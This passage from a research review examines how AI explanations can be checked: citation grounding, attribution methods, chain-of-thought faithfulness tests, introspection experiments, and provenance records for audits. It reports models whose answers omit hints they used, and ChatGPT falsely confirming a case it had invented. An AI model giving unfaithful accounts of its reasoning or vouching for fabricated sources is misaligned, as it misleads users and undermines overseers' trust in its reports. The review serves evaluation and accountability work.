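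The answers matched the reference answers a little less well. The share of expected short answers on ASQA fell from 42.3% to 41.0%, and a measure of word overlap on LFQA fell from 39.9 to 32.3. Wan and colleagues report that the decline was smaller when people judged correctness. Some loss is still plausible because a model that can use only the selected sentences can't fill a gap from memory, though that restriction is mostly an advantage for a grounded explanation.

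A sentence can misrepresent its source even when the evidence was chosen first. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Crucible, a report writer that drafts short question-and-answer pairs from the documents, finds a passage that answers each question, and condenses it into one sentence with one citation. An automated scorer accepted only 59.5% of these citations, hardly more than the 57.1% for GPTResearcher, a more conventional research agent. BulletPoints, which extracts its content from the documents, reached 83.5%. This suggests that many citation failures occur when a model rewrites the passage. Crucible's clearest advantage was completeness, with its reports covering 58.4% of the key facts, compared with 17.7% for GPTResearcher's.

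Adding a verification step raised Crucible's citation support to 93.2%, but the step used the scorer's own prompts, and Dietz and colleagues warn that this circularity may explain the high score. They used the same system in *Insider Knowledge* (2026) to test how much a developer can gain from knowing how the evaluator works. After inspecting examples, they believed that the original citations were not generally wrong. The verified version tended to choose passages that supported the claims more clearly, which would still help a reader who checks them.

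Adding citations after the text is written is more flexible than citing while writing, since it works on text from any source. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, mostly using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Later citation usually found more of the expected sources. On FEVER, a set of factual claims, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the expected citations, while later citation scored 75% and covered 74%. Human reviewers found that all the claims had proper support in 78% of the texts with later citations and 69% of those cited during writing. But 37% of the texts with later citations and 41% of the others contained a citation that was invented or came from outside the reference set. The methods differed in more than timing, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

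When sources are added after the text is written, the main risk is that a search returns the closest passage even if none supports the claim. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested a method that writes an answer and then searches for evidence sentence by sentence. On ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields, it scored 82.5 for finding the right documents but only 32.7 for finding the right passages. On ASQA it scored 93.7 and 75.1, but that test averaged only 1.6 documents per question, so the search had few to choose from.

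Better methods can recover some of the lost links. Wan and colleagues gave a model finished answers and had it reconstruct a program that could have produced each one. People had already marked the relevant source sentences, and the method scored 46.7 for finding them, compared with 13.1 for an ordinary prompt and 9.6 for similarity search. The reconstructed program shows one way the answer could have been produced from the sources, but it isn't evidence that the model produced it that way.

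Attributing claims after the text is written has one advantage for readers: they can see when no source was found for a claim. With evidence-first writing, every sentence has a citation, so a sentence that a model distorted while shortening a passage looks as well supported as an accurate one. A system that chooses its evidence first still needs to compare each finished sentence with its cited passages and withhold or mark those that fail. This check is easier than searching for sources afterwards, because the system has already identified the few source sentences to compare.

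## What counts as evidence for a claim about why the system produced its output?

A program can check whether a passage supports a sentence, but that check doesn't show why the system wrote the sentence. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's reply to "Why did you answer that?" isn't evidence about the mechanism either. To produce the reply, the model runs again and predicts a likely continuation of the conversation, just as it did for the answer. A true account of the mechanism would draw on the training data, the model's parameters or its activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text. If the model has no access to these while it generates the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. In Sarkar's view, requesting the answer and the explanation in one prompt makes no difference.

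Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a legal brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases. The confirmation came from the same process as the invented case, so it added no evidence.

Sarkar accepts that such text can be useful. If an assistant writes a spreadsheet formula, most users need a description of what the formula does more than an account of how the network produced it, and they can check the description against the formula. Sarkar objects to presenting the text as insight into the model. He proposes that when a user asks for an explanation, the system should first state that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

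### Can a model report on its own processing?

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the model has no access to what happened inside it. A language model keeps some of the activations it computed for earlier text and reuses them as it writes more, so the run that produces the explanation can use some of the activations from the run that produced the answer.

Researchers have used concept injection to test whether models can use this access. They find a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, add it to the model's activations during an unrelated task, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Because they chose the concept, they know what a correct report would be. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can answer accurately in some circumstances. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models*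 (2026), a model described an "overly intense, high-volume concept" after researchers injected the pattern for text in capitals.

The experiment in *Latent Introspection* (2026) rules out the possibility that the model identifies an injected concept by reading it in its own earlier output. The researchers fixed the text of the first turn, injected the concept while the model processed that turn, and stopped the injection before asking the model about the concept. The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so any accuracy above chance must have depended on the model's internal state.

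Other results are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The result suggested that the model had information about itself that its behaviour alone doesn't provide. But when other researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

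These experiments count against the strongest form of Sarkar's claim, that a self-report can never reflect the mechanism. But they are of little use to an explanation interface, because detecting one strong, artificial signal is probably much easier than working out which of several ordinary influences changed a decision. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also warns that the setting is unlike training or normal use. Nor does the wording of a particular report show whether it is accurate. A log of the conversation is therefore evidence that the model gave a reason, but not that this was the actual reason for its output.

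### Reasoning written before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because it comes first, so it is a better candidate for evidence than an explanation written afterwards. A common test of its faithfulness is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful account should mention it.

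*Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes results in which models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) found more acknowledgement, but the figure depended on how it was counted. A Claude Sonnet judge rated 69.7% of cases faithful, while a pipeline that combined text patterns with another model gave 82.6%. For sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. One possible reason is that a keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

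The same study found a large gap between the reasoning and the answer that followed it:

| Model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint | Answers that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These rates come from keyword matching and are rough, but counting errors are unlikely to explain differences this large. An interface that hides the reasoning would therefore remove nearly every mention of the hint.

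*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes other tests. Researchers can edit the written steps, or remove the knowledge behind a step from the model's parameters, and see whether the answer changes. However, removing irrelevant or shuffled content can also change the scores substantially, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the step mattered. The hint test can mislead too, because a model with a small reasoning budget may omit an influence it would otherwise have mentioned. Sun reports that training a model to do better on one test didn't consistently improve its results on others. A single "faithfulness score" therefore means little unless the interface states which test produced it.

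An interface can truthfully label the model's reasoning text "Reasoning the model wrote before answering". To claim that a particular step led to the answer, it needs a test that changes or deletes that step, lets the model continue and compares the new answer with the original.

### When the decision is a sum

Much firmer claims are possible when the decision is simple arithmetic. An additive model calculates a score by adding a separate contribution for each input. Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, works out which sentences one family of such models justifies. In these models, each contribution is a weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and that of a reference case, such as an average applicant:

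score = baseline + Σ *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *rᵢ*)

The baseline is the reference applicant's score. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the bank approves any score of 0 or more. An applicant's debt contributes −1.2, a short credit history −0.4 and income +0.9. Added to the baseline, these give a score of −0.2, so the bank refuses the loan.

| Sentence | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Debt was the largest factor against you" | Debt has the most negative contribution (−1.2, against −0.4 for history) | Passes |
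| "Income counted against you" | Income's contribution is +0.9, not negative | Fails |
| "With a typical history, we would have approved the loan" | A rerun with the reference history gives 0.5 − 1.2 + 0 + 0.9 = +0.2 | Passes |

The list of contributions is enough evidence for the sentences about debt and income. The sentence about history describes a hypothetical application, so the bank should rerun the whole decision with that input changed. Adding back the 0.4 by hand gives the same total here, but the bank's software might calculate another input from the history, or refuse some applicants under a separate rule.

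"Debt was the reason for the refusal" would be harder to defend. With typical debt, the score would have been +1.0, but a typical history alone would also have been enough for approval. Although debt was the largest factor, calling it "the reason" suggests that nothing else could have changed the result.

Each contribution also depends on the reference used for comparison. In the credit-scoring example above, changing the comparison group changed which reasons a lender would list, and it can even reverse a reason's direction. Suppose the applicant earns €40,000, the average applicant earns €31,000 and each extra €1,000 adds 0.1 to the score. Income then contributes +0.9. If the bank instead compares the applicant with successful applicants, who earn €46,000 on average, income contributes −0.6. The baseline rises by 1.5, so the total is still −0.2, but the claim "Income counted against you"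 now passes. The interface should therefore state the comparison, as in "Compared with an average applicant, your income raised your score".

Berman applied this approach to a tool that Swedish spine clinics use to predict the results of surgery. A pain level of 4 is mild and raises the predicted chance of success when compared with an average patient's 6, but it is severe and lowers that chance when compared with an ideal patient's 1.

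A true sentence can still leave a false impression. Berman imagines a bank that adds up the digits of an applicant's annual income and approves the loan if the sum is even. Someone who earns €31,000 gets the loan because 3 + 1 = 4. The bank tells every applicant that it decided "on the basis of your income", which is always true, but an unsuccessful applicant with a modest income will probably conclude that their income was too low. In the linear models that Berman studies, "Your relatively low income lowered your score" doesn't mislead in this way, because the weight on income has the same sign for everyone. If a lower income lowers one applicant's score, it lowers every applicant's.

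The weights describe the model rather than the world. If two inputs tend to rise and fall together, such as the severity and duration of back pain, the model may give one of them a weight in an unexpected direction. Similarly, a model may give a lower score to applicants with more debt even if those applicants are not more likely to default, so a claim about who is likely to default needs evidence about applicants.

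### Putting feature attributions into words

Neural networks and many other models don't calculate their scores as a simple sum of inputs, so each input's contribution can't be read directly from the model. Methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate these contributions instead. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one case. SHAP averages how much the output changes when an input is added to different combinations of the others. Both produce a list like the one in the loan example, but their numbers don't support all the same claims.

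Suppose a model deducts one point only if an applicant has both high debt and a short credit history. SHAP's averaging splits the deduction equally, giving each input −0.5. A reader would expect that changing the debt to a typical value would recover half a point. Rerunning the model with that change recovers the whole point, because the deduction requires both conditions. The attribution is a reasonable way to divide the deduction, but it is a poor guide to what would have changed the decision.

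An attribution doesn't show which property of a value mattered, such as whether it was too high or too low. Suppose a model gives lower scores to applicants with unusually high incomes, and SHAP assigns −0.3 to an income of €90,000. A language model that receives only "income: −0.3" could easily write "Your income was too low". Even the accurate wording "Your relatively high income counted against you" could mislead because, as Berman notes, opaque models offer no guarantee that the same pattern holds for other cases.

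The estimate may also be wrong. For example, LIME's simple model may fit the system badly. Sun describes two common checks. The first is to delete the inputs that the method ranked highest and see whether the model's confidence falls. The second is to keep only those inputs and see whether the prediction stays the same. Neither is conclusive, because an application with most of its fields missing may differ from anything in the model's training data.

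Asking a language model to describe the attributions adds another source of error. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues used questions that people had asked a dialogue system about predictions of credit approval and diabetes risk. The system had answered with templates. The researchers had a GPT model write 20 alternative answers from the same information, with instructions not to add anything. Nine experts and eleven laypeople rated the answers, though not everyone rated all of them.

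For SHAP explanations, the experts rated the templates 4.55 out of 5 for factual correctness and the GPT answers 2.35. Some errors came from a chart whose axis the developers had flipped for lay users, so that positive bars pointed to a good result. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes read the chart the usual way and got the direction wrong. These ratings are uncertain because each average covers only 20 ratings of five answers, the experts' agreement on correctness was low, and a technical fault hid the SHAP charts from some participants. Laypeople also rated the GPT answers lower (3.29 against 3.91), but that difference was not statistically significant.

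The GPT model did as well as the templates (experts rated them 4.60 and 4.52) when explanations drew on domain knowledge, such as an argument about why glucose tests matter. The prompt supplied these arguments as text, so the model only had to rephrase them. Berman points out that such external knowledge is not grounded in the model that made the prediction. In this study, the language model was therefore most accurate on the explanations that revealed least about why the system made its decision.

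TalkToModel, a dialogue system that answers questions about a model's predictions, uses templates to avoid such errors. In Berman's illustration, it answers with a numbered ranking of features by importance, with back pain first. The template includes only the features' names and order, not the patient's pain level or whether pain raised or lowered the prediction, so it can't produce a claim like "Your pain was too severe". The text therefore matches the analysis, but the template doesn't ensure that the analysis matches the model or stop readers from guessing the direction of the effect.

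A template could safely include more than a ranking, for example "SHAP estimates that your income lowered your score by 0.3 compared with an average applicant". The program should display "A lower income would have changed the result" only if it has rerun the model with a lower income and the result changed.

### Did the answer come from the cited document?

Sarkar makes an exception for source citations, such as those in Microsoft Copilot, and calls them true explanations because they rely on mechanisms and authorities separate from the model. The experiments on post-rationalized citations undermine this exception, because a citation alone doesn't show where an answer came from.

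A natural test is to remove the document and ask again. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for the effect of a document *d* on a claim *c*:

CAS(*d*, *c*) = Pr(*c* | *d* present) − Pr(*c* | *d* removed)

If the model makes the claim with a probability of 0.95 when the document is present and 0.20 when it is absent, the score is the difference, 0.75. A score near zero means removing the document barely changed the probability of the claim. A developer who can't see the probabilities can run the model many times with and without the document and count how often the claim appears in each case.

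A system can also keep the document and edit it, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge did with dates. The table shows which sentence each kind of evidence would justify:

| Evidence | Sentence it justifies |
|---|---|
| A log shows that the document was in the model's input | "The system retrieved this document" |
| The claim follows from the document | "This document supports the statement" |
| Removing the document changes the answer | "Without this document, the answer would have been different" |
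| Changing a date in all the documents changes the date in the answer | "The date came from the retrieved documents" |

A low removal score doesn't show that the model did not use the document. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives the example of a compliance assistant that cites paragraph 7 of a regulation, and counts the citation as valid only if removing that paragraph changes the decision. But if paragraph 9 repeats the rule, removing either paragraph alone may not change the decision, and both would then score zero even if the model used them.

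Removing every document avoids the problem of repetition, but if the answer stays the same, that shows only that the model can produce it from memory. The model may still have taken it from a document the first time. Abbas and colleagues measured how often this happens with a Qwen model of about seven billion parameters. The model could give the right value for 220 claims without any passages. When the researchers edited the passages, the model followed the edited text for 191 of those claims and answered from memory for the other 29.

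This helps explain why removing passages was a weak test in their comparison. They scored each method by AUROC, here the chance that it gives a higher score to a random claim the model drew from memory than to a random claim from the passages. Random guessing gives 0.5. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and removing all of them scored 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, which removes many random combinations of passages, scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it with.

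The best methods, which compare the model's probabilities with and without the passages at the exact word in dispute, averaged 0.79. They were still too inaccurate for warning labels, since at most 45% of the claims they flagged came from memory. If missing such a claim is *c* times as bad as flagging a sound one, flagging is worthwhile only when that share exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. For a legal research tool, a missed claim might reasonably count as five times as bad, which lowers the threshold to about 17%. At that ratio, flagging cut the total weighted error by 46% for the largest Qwen model, but only when the system flagged 35% of the claims.

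Editing is the more informative test, but it is easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave the model the original year. This roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. To show that a date came from one document, the test must change only that document. If the other documents still give the original date, the model has to choose between two conflicting dates, which is a different task.

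Larger models may also detect the edit. In 25.7% of records, replies from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model included both the edited and original values and an objection to the source. Replies from the smaller models almost never did. A test program should count such replies separately, since they draw on both the document and memory. Wallat and colleagues treat sensitivity to edits as a necessary condition for a faithful citation, so failing the test makes a citation suspect, but a citation that passes could still be unfaithful.

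### Explaining why a model is uncertain

Some fact-checking systems show a verdict with a certainty score, such as "False, 62% certain", but don't explain the uncertainty. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, present a method called CLUE that first finds the parts of the evidence that seem to affect the model's certainty and then has the model describe them. It works on a claim and two or more pieces of evidence:

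1. A program reads the probabilities the model gives to three verdicts (supported, refuted and neutral) and calculates their entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.90.
2. The program uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on other words, to find pairs of text spans with strong links. It might link "rose in 2020" in the claim with "fell throughout 2020" in the evidence.
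3. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The three pairs with the strongest links go into a prompt, and the original model writes a verdict and an explanation of its certainty that refers to them.

To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input. They measured how much this changed the entropy and whether the new explanation mentioned the added word. Faithful explanations should mention the added word more often when it has a larger effect. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation between mentions and effects was negative for all three models and both datasets (−0.03 to −0.13), so the explanations mentioned less influential words slightly more often. CLUE raised the correlation to between 0.005 and 0.089. A variant that also steered the model's attention towards the selected spans reached 0.020 to 0.102.

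That is a real improvement, but from a very low level. A correlation of 0.102 means that whether the explanation mentioned a word accounts for about 1% of the variation in the word's effect. The explanations also left out much of what the prompt supplied, covering at most 44% of the selected span pairs. In the steered variant, 20% to 77% of the pairs they mentioned were not among those selected. People ranked the version without steering slightly higher for overall quality, although it was less faithful.

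Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put CLUE's explanations of uncertainty into a fact-checking interface. The researchers made small edits by hand where the text left out the spans or the certainty score, which a live product couldn't do for every claim. Each explanation presented text spans as the evidence that had most affected the system's certainty. This is a causal claim, but the spans came from attention weights. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that such weights can't show whether a source caused an answer, because a model that answers from memory can still attend to a passage that agrees with its answer.

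CLUE's evidence justifies a more modest explanation, such as "The system is 62% certain. These two passages disagree about the date." Before claiming that the disagreement lowered the certainty, the interface should remove one passage and run the model again. If the certainty rises to 85%, the interface can report that change, but the model's higher certainty doesn't show that the remaining passage is correct.

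### Signals inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to read a network's computation directly. Some look for a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, and others look for a circuit, a group of connected parts that carry out a step together. Sun describes recent work that uses these patterns and circuits to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation. The same evidence might support a sentence in an explanation interface, but it would need further testing.

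Suppose a language model assesses loan applications, and researchers find an internal pattern that appears whenever the applicant lives in a poor district. This shows that the model represents something about the district, which is unsurprising if the form includes a postcode, but not that the district affected the decision. To test that, the researchers have to suppress the pattern when the model processes a refused application and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. They also need to suppress unrelated patterns of similar strength for comparison, because any large disturbance might change the output.

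If only the district pattern changes the decision when suppressed, the bank could tell the applicant, "In our test, suppressing a signal linked to your district changed this result." The evidence would not support saying "We refused the loan because of your district", because the pattern may also carry information about income, or the researchers may have misunderstood what it represents.

Researchers can check their reading of a signal on tasks where they already know what happened inside the model. In concept injection, for example, they chose the concept themselves. Sun also mentions tasks where the output reveals which intermediate steps must have taken place. If a model has to combine 3, 4 and 5 and gives 35, it probably added 3 and 4 before multiplying by 5, while 23 suggests that it multiplied 4 by 5 first. Researchers can then test whether a method finds the right step. But success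 on tasks like these doesn't guarantee success on loan applications. Sun also warns that the selected signals may capture only part of the computation and don't amount to a complete causal account.

Some findings describe how a model usually behaves, not why it gave a particular answer. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which van Dort and Heuss found that an eight-billion-parameter model generates citations through shallow heuristics that run in parallel with the answer. That gives a developer good reason to distrust the model's citations in general, but it doesn't justify telling a user that a particular citation played no part in the answer.

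These methods also require access to a model's activations, which companies that offer closed models usually don't expose. A bank that rents such a model can change the inputs and compare the outputs, but it would need the provider's help to examine the activations.

Many applicants would most like to read "Your postcode played no part in this decision". Interpretability methods are poorly suited to supporting this claim, because failing to find a signal doesn't show that none exists. The bank can get more direct evidence by changing only the postcode and running the decision again, several times if the output varies. If the result changes, the claim is false. If it stays the same for a range of postcodes, the bank can say that changing the postcode made no difference in those tests, although the district may still have influenced the decision through other details, such as the applicant's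 school or employer.

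## What must a deployed system record so that its explanations can be checked later?

On the day it refuses an application, a bank can rerun it with a different postcode to see whether the result changes. If the applicant complains a year later, the bank may be unable to run this test because its supplier has retired the model or its own staff have changed the rules. It can then rely only on what it stored at the time of the decision.

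Design documents are a poor substitute for records of what a system did. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, points out that documentation describes what developers intended rather than what happened. A published description of a model doesn't change when someone edits the prompt or search settings of the system in use. The link between an example and the prompt and run behind it is also easy to lose. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for industrial procurement, gives examples of how its developers prepared training data, but acknowledges that nobody has established the prompt templates and run details behind them.

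### One record for each explanation

| Part of the record | What it holds | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot | The exact data the system used, including any gaps | Whether the figures were right at the time |
| Source versions | Each document's version, the passages retrieved and the date | Whether the source contained the statement then |
| Model and prompt versions | The model requested, the model name returned, the settings and the prompt | Which system wrote the text |
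| Tool calls | Every call and its result, including failures | Whether a fact is absent because none exists or because a request failed |
| Claims and bindings | Each claim and its links to evidence | Which evidence supports which statement |
| Check results | Each check, its version and its outcome, including for blocked claims | Whether the system followed its specification |
| Text shown | The exact words and labels on the screen | What the user read |

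A deployed system should record failed calls because they limit how strongly anyone can interpret a claim, as *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) explains in the context of AI for scientific research. The system should also store the passages it retrieved but did not cite, because they can influence the answer even when every citation points to an authentic document (*ProvenAI*, 2026).

For the sleep tracker's day of 2,100 steps, a short record might look like this:

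```json
{
  "explanation": "ex-20418",
  "written": "2026-10-06T07:02:11Z",
  "input": {"day": "2026-10-05", "steps": "snapshot-881",
            "received": 72, "expected": 96,
            "history": "snapshot-882", "source": "phone-steps 4.12"},
  "specification": "v6",
  "model": {"requested": "model-a", "returned": "model-a-0813"},
  "prompt": "day-summary-v9",
  "tool_calls": [
    {"call": "sum_steps", "status": "ok", "result": 2100},
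    {"call": "get_sleep", "status": "timeout"}],
  "claims": [
    {"type": "step_count", "binding": "snapshot-881", "check": "pass"},
    {"type": "evening_missing", "binding": "snapshot-881", "check": "pass"},
    {"type": "below_usual", "binding": "snapshot-882", "check": "fail",
     "reason": "2100 is above the cut-off of 1800"}],
  "shown": "You walked at least 2,100 steps, recorded up to 6 p.m. Phone data are missing for the evening."
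}
```

An auditor can add up the records in snapshot-881, get 2,100, and see why the app left out the comparison. The timeout shows that the app had no sleep figure because a request failed, not because the user took off the wristband.

So that its explanation of a loan refusal can be checked later, a bank should store the version of the scoring software, the applicant's data after any preparation, the contribution of each input, the reference applicant used to calculate those contributions, and the result of every rerun with changed inputs. The rerun results are the most important to store because the bank may not be able to repeat the reruns.

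### Describing where a result came from

W3C PROV is a standard vocabulary for provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that maintains many web standards. It has three main elements. An *entity* is a thing, such as a data file or a sentence. An *activity* is a process that uses or creates entities. An *agent* is a person, organization or program with responsibility for an activity. Named relations connect them:

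- The displayed sentence *wasGeneratedBy* the step that assembled the text.
- That step *used* the total of 2,100.
- The total *wasDerivedFrom* the 72 step records.
- The step *wasAssociatedWith* the company that runs the app.

An auditor follows these relations backwards from the sentence to the raw records. Because the vocabulary is shared, records from the phone, the app and a model provider can in principle be linked into one chain. But PROV only describes how a claim was produced. A flawless PROV record could show that a model derived "You were stressed" from step counts, even though step counts may not support that claim.

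Database research also distinguishes *where-provenance*, the location a value came from, from *why-provenance*, the set of source items that justify a result's existence. *PRISMA* (Neves, Correa and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to Buneman, Khanna and Tan. Suppose a bank's program lists applicants whose debt exceeds the limit for their type of loan, and a refusal letter to one of them mentions a debt of €18,000. The where-provenance of the €18,000 is the debt field in that person's application. The why-provenance of the person's place on the list is the application and the row in another table that sets the limit at €15,000. A link from the figure to the application would be correct but would omit the limit, which is also needed to explain the refusal. Methods that insert or verify single values, such as SymGen and Proof-Carrying Numbers, mostly supply where-provenance.

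For a language model, no query defines which items justify the result, so someone has to find them by experiment. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, look for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer. They call a selection of sentences "verifiable provenance" if the model's answer from those sentences alone is equivalent to its answer from the full text. The selection is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

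Models often fail to identify a set of sentences that is enough to reproduce their answer. When the researchers asked three models to list the sentences behind an answer, the listed sentences reproduced it in only 65%, 74% and 53% of cases. Removing sentences one at a time finds a working set, but took more than two hours per document of about 9,000 tokens. The researchers' program, BLIP, quickly narrows the text down and then removes the remaining unnecessary sentences, using about as much computation as answering the original question. It can also return several minimal sets, which helps when two paragraphs contain the same rule.

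Lin and colleagues describe BLIP's results as guaranteed to reproduce the answer, because the program reruns the model to confirm it. But when the wording differs, another model judges whether the two answers are equivalent, and such judgments were correct about 94% of the time in their tests. A model might also reproduce a memorized answer when given an almost irrelevant sentence. This risk is small for the police records that motivated the work, since a model is unlikely to have memorized which officer used force in a particular case, but it is larger for famous facts.

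### Evidence-linked argument graphs

A system can also restrict which claims enter its record. In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, Moghaddam (2026) proposes that a model draft the justification for each decision as a graph, and that only graphs that pass fixed rules enter the official record. A graph can contain claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and statements of uncertainty. The idea comes from safety certification, where engineers set out claims, arguments and evidence in a structured form.

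Suppose a public office is assessing an application for a benefit. The system organizes the case into people, events and relationships, and retrieves relevant documents from approved sources. The model then drafts the graph, in which each claim has to name the identifiers of retrieved evidence. "The applicant's income is below the limit" might link to a payslip and to the rule that sets the limit. An ordinary program, the validation kernel, then tests five conditions:

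1. Each claim links to at least one piece of evidence, or carries the label "assumption" and goes to a person for approval.
2. The evidence comes from an authorized type of source.
3. All the steps required for this kind of decision are present, such as an identity check.
4. No claims directly contradict each other, unless the graph represents the conflict openly.
5. Everything the model wrote has a record of the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits.

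If the graph passes, the system stores it with a PROV record. If it fails, the program lists the broken rules, and the system retrieves new evidence, redrafts the graph or asks a person to correct it. An auditor can later reconstruct a decision by following the links from the top claim down to the evidence. The PROV record identifies the model version that drafted each part and the reviewer who approved or changed it.

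Moghaddam offers worked examples and arguments from the design, but no measurements on real cases. The central promise, that unsupported claims can't enter the record without review, is also too strong. The first condition tests only whether a link exists, so a claim about income that links to a genuine birth certificate would pass all five conditions if the office accepts birth certificates as evidence. Catching it requires checking whether the evidence supports the claim, and automatic checks of this kind make many errors.

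The reasons in a graph may also be supported but unfaithful if separate software had already refused the benefit. They are faithful only if the decision depends on the graph, for example because the office can't refuse anyone until a graph has passed.

### Two limits of a complete history

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that alter engineering designs and run simulations on them. Its running example is a metal plate that cools a battery. Two simulation reports might agree on the plate's temperature and have full provenance, yet both depend on the same faulty mesh, the grid that divides the plate into small cells for the calculation. The second report would then add little support, because the mesh error would affect both.

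Complete lineage lets someone check whether two pieces of evidence share a source, but it doesn't make them independent. Wang and colleagues treat a shared source as a problem only if an error in it could affect the quantity in question and nothing controls for that error. They also insist on checking what the tools actually used, since two tools chosen for their independence may read the same stored file. In the sleep tracker, a daily total and a weekly chart that both come from the phone's step counter will agree even if the counter is broken.

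A second warning is that replaying an old version of a system may not show how the current version works. A simulation of the old plate, with eight channels, may rerun perfectly and still not apply to a new plate with twelve. Similarly, a bank that reruns last year's refusal on an archived copy of its software can show what happened last year, but not how its current software treats debt. The archived version is the right one to run for a complaint about the old refusal, but not for a statement on the bank's website about how it assesses applications today.

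A complete record can still be wrong. In one of the prototypes, the program that translated design data reported that a part's mounting interface matched the requirement, although the data already contained a fact showing that it did not.

### When evidence goes stale

Wang and colleagues handle change by giving every result two statuses. One records what happened, such as "committed in March", and nobody edits it later. The other records whether the result is still valid, invalid or unresolved. When a data file, model or rule changes, a program follows the dependencies from it to the affected results. Those it reaches through confirmed dependencies become invalid, and those it reaches only through uncertain ones become unresolved.

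In the researchers' simulation, which hid 20% of the dependencies, ignoring the uncertain links missed 38% of the affected results. Treating every uncertain link as real missed none and wrongly included an average of 0.065 results per run, while the three-way method left an average of 1.77 per run for someone to resolve. The graphs were artificial, but the findings support rechecking too much rather than too little.

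Some claims go out of date more easily than others. "You walked at least 2,100 steps" needs correcting if the phone uploads the missing evening's data the next day, but not if the language model that wrote the sentence is replaced. A cited statement needs rechecking when the publisher corrects the source. Claims about the system go out of date most easily, because an attribution or a rerun describes one version of one model.

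*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows that results can change even when the model name and prompts stay the same. In the study, language models from several providers decided how much to invest in invented start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than the others. A year later, the same dated model name and identical prompts gave a gap of €12,966, and a repeat five weeks later gave nearly the same gap as the second test. The cause remains unknown. The 2025 program did not store the name of the model that answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to confirm it.

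The other three models from 2025 were no longer available by the same route. Google and Mistral had retired two of them, and the company hosting the third had withdrawn it from the service used in the tests. On 8 October 2026, Google also began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer model's premium for elite universities was about 50% larger on a standardized scale (0.61 against 0.41), so an audit of the older model describes the newer one poorly.

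Providers give limited warning. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice for generally available models, but gave three months for the models in the study. Google promises no fixed period for stable models, and none of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that a model will stay the same. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the model.

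### Monitoring models and sources

Facchini recommends storing the model version with every response and repeating audits whenever the model changes. Some changes have no public date, so a team can't rely on announcements alone to decide when to repeat an audit. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. A team should therefore rerun a fixed set of test cases on a schedule and after every known change to the model, prompt, search index or data preparation.

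The team also has to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. The premium for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in five weeks. Facchini reads the fall as instability rather than a change in the model. The premium had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the first test.

Useful figures to watch for an explanation interface include the share of claims that fail each check and the share of sentences without a binding. A sudden fall in failures may mean a new model is better or the checker has stopped working. Including a few deliberately false claims in every test run shows which has happened.

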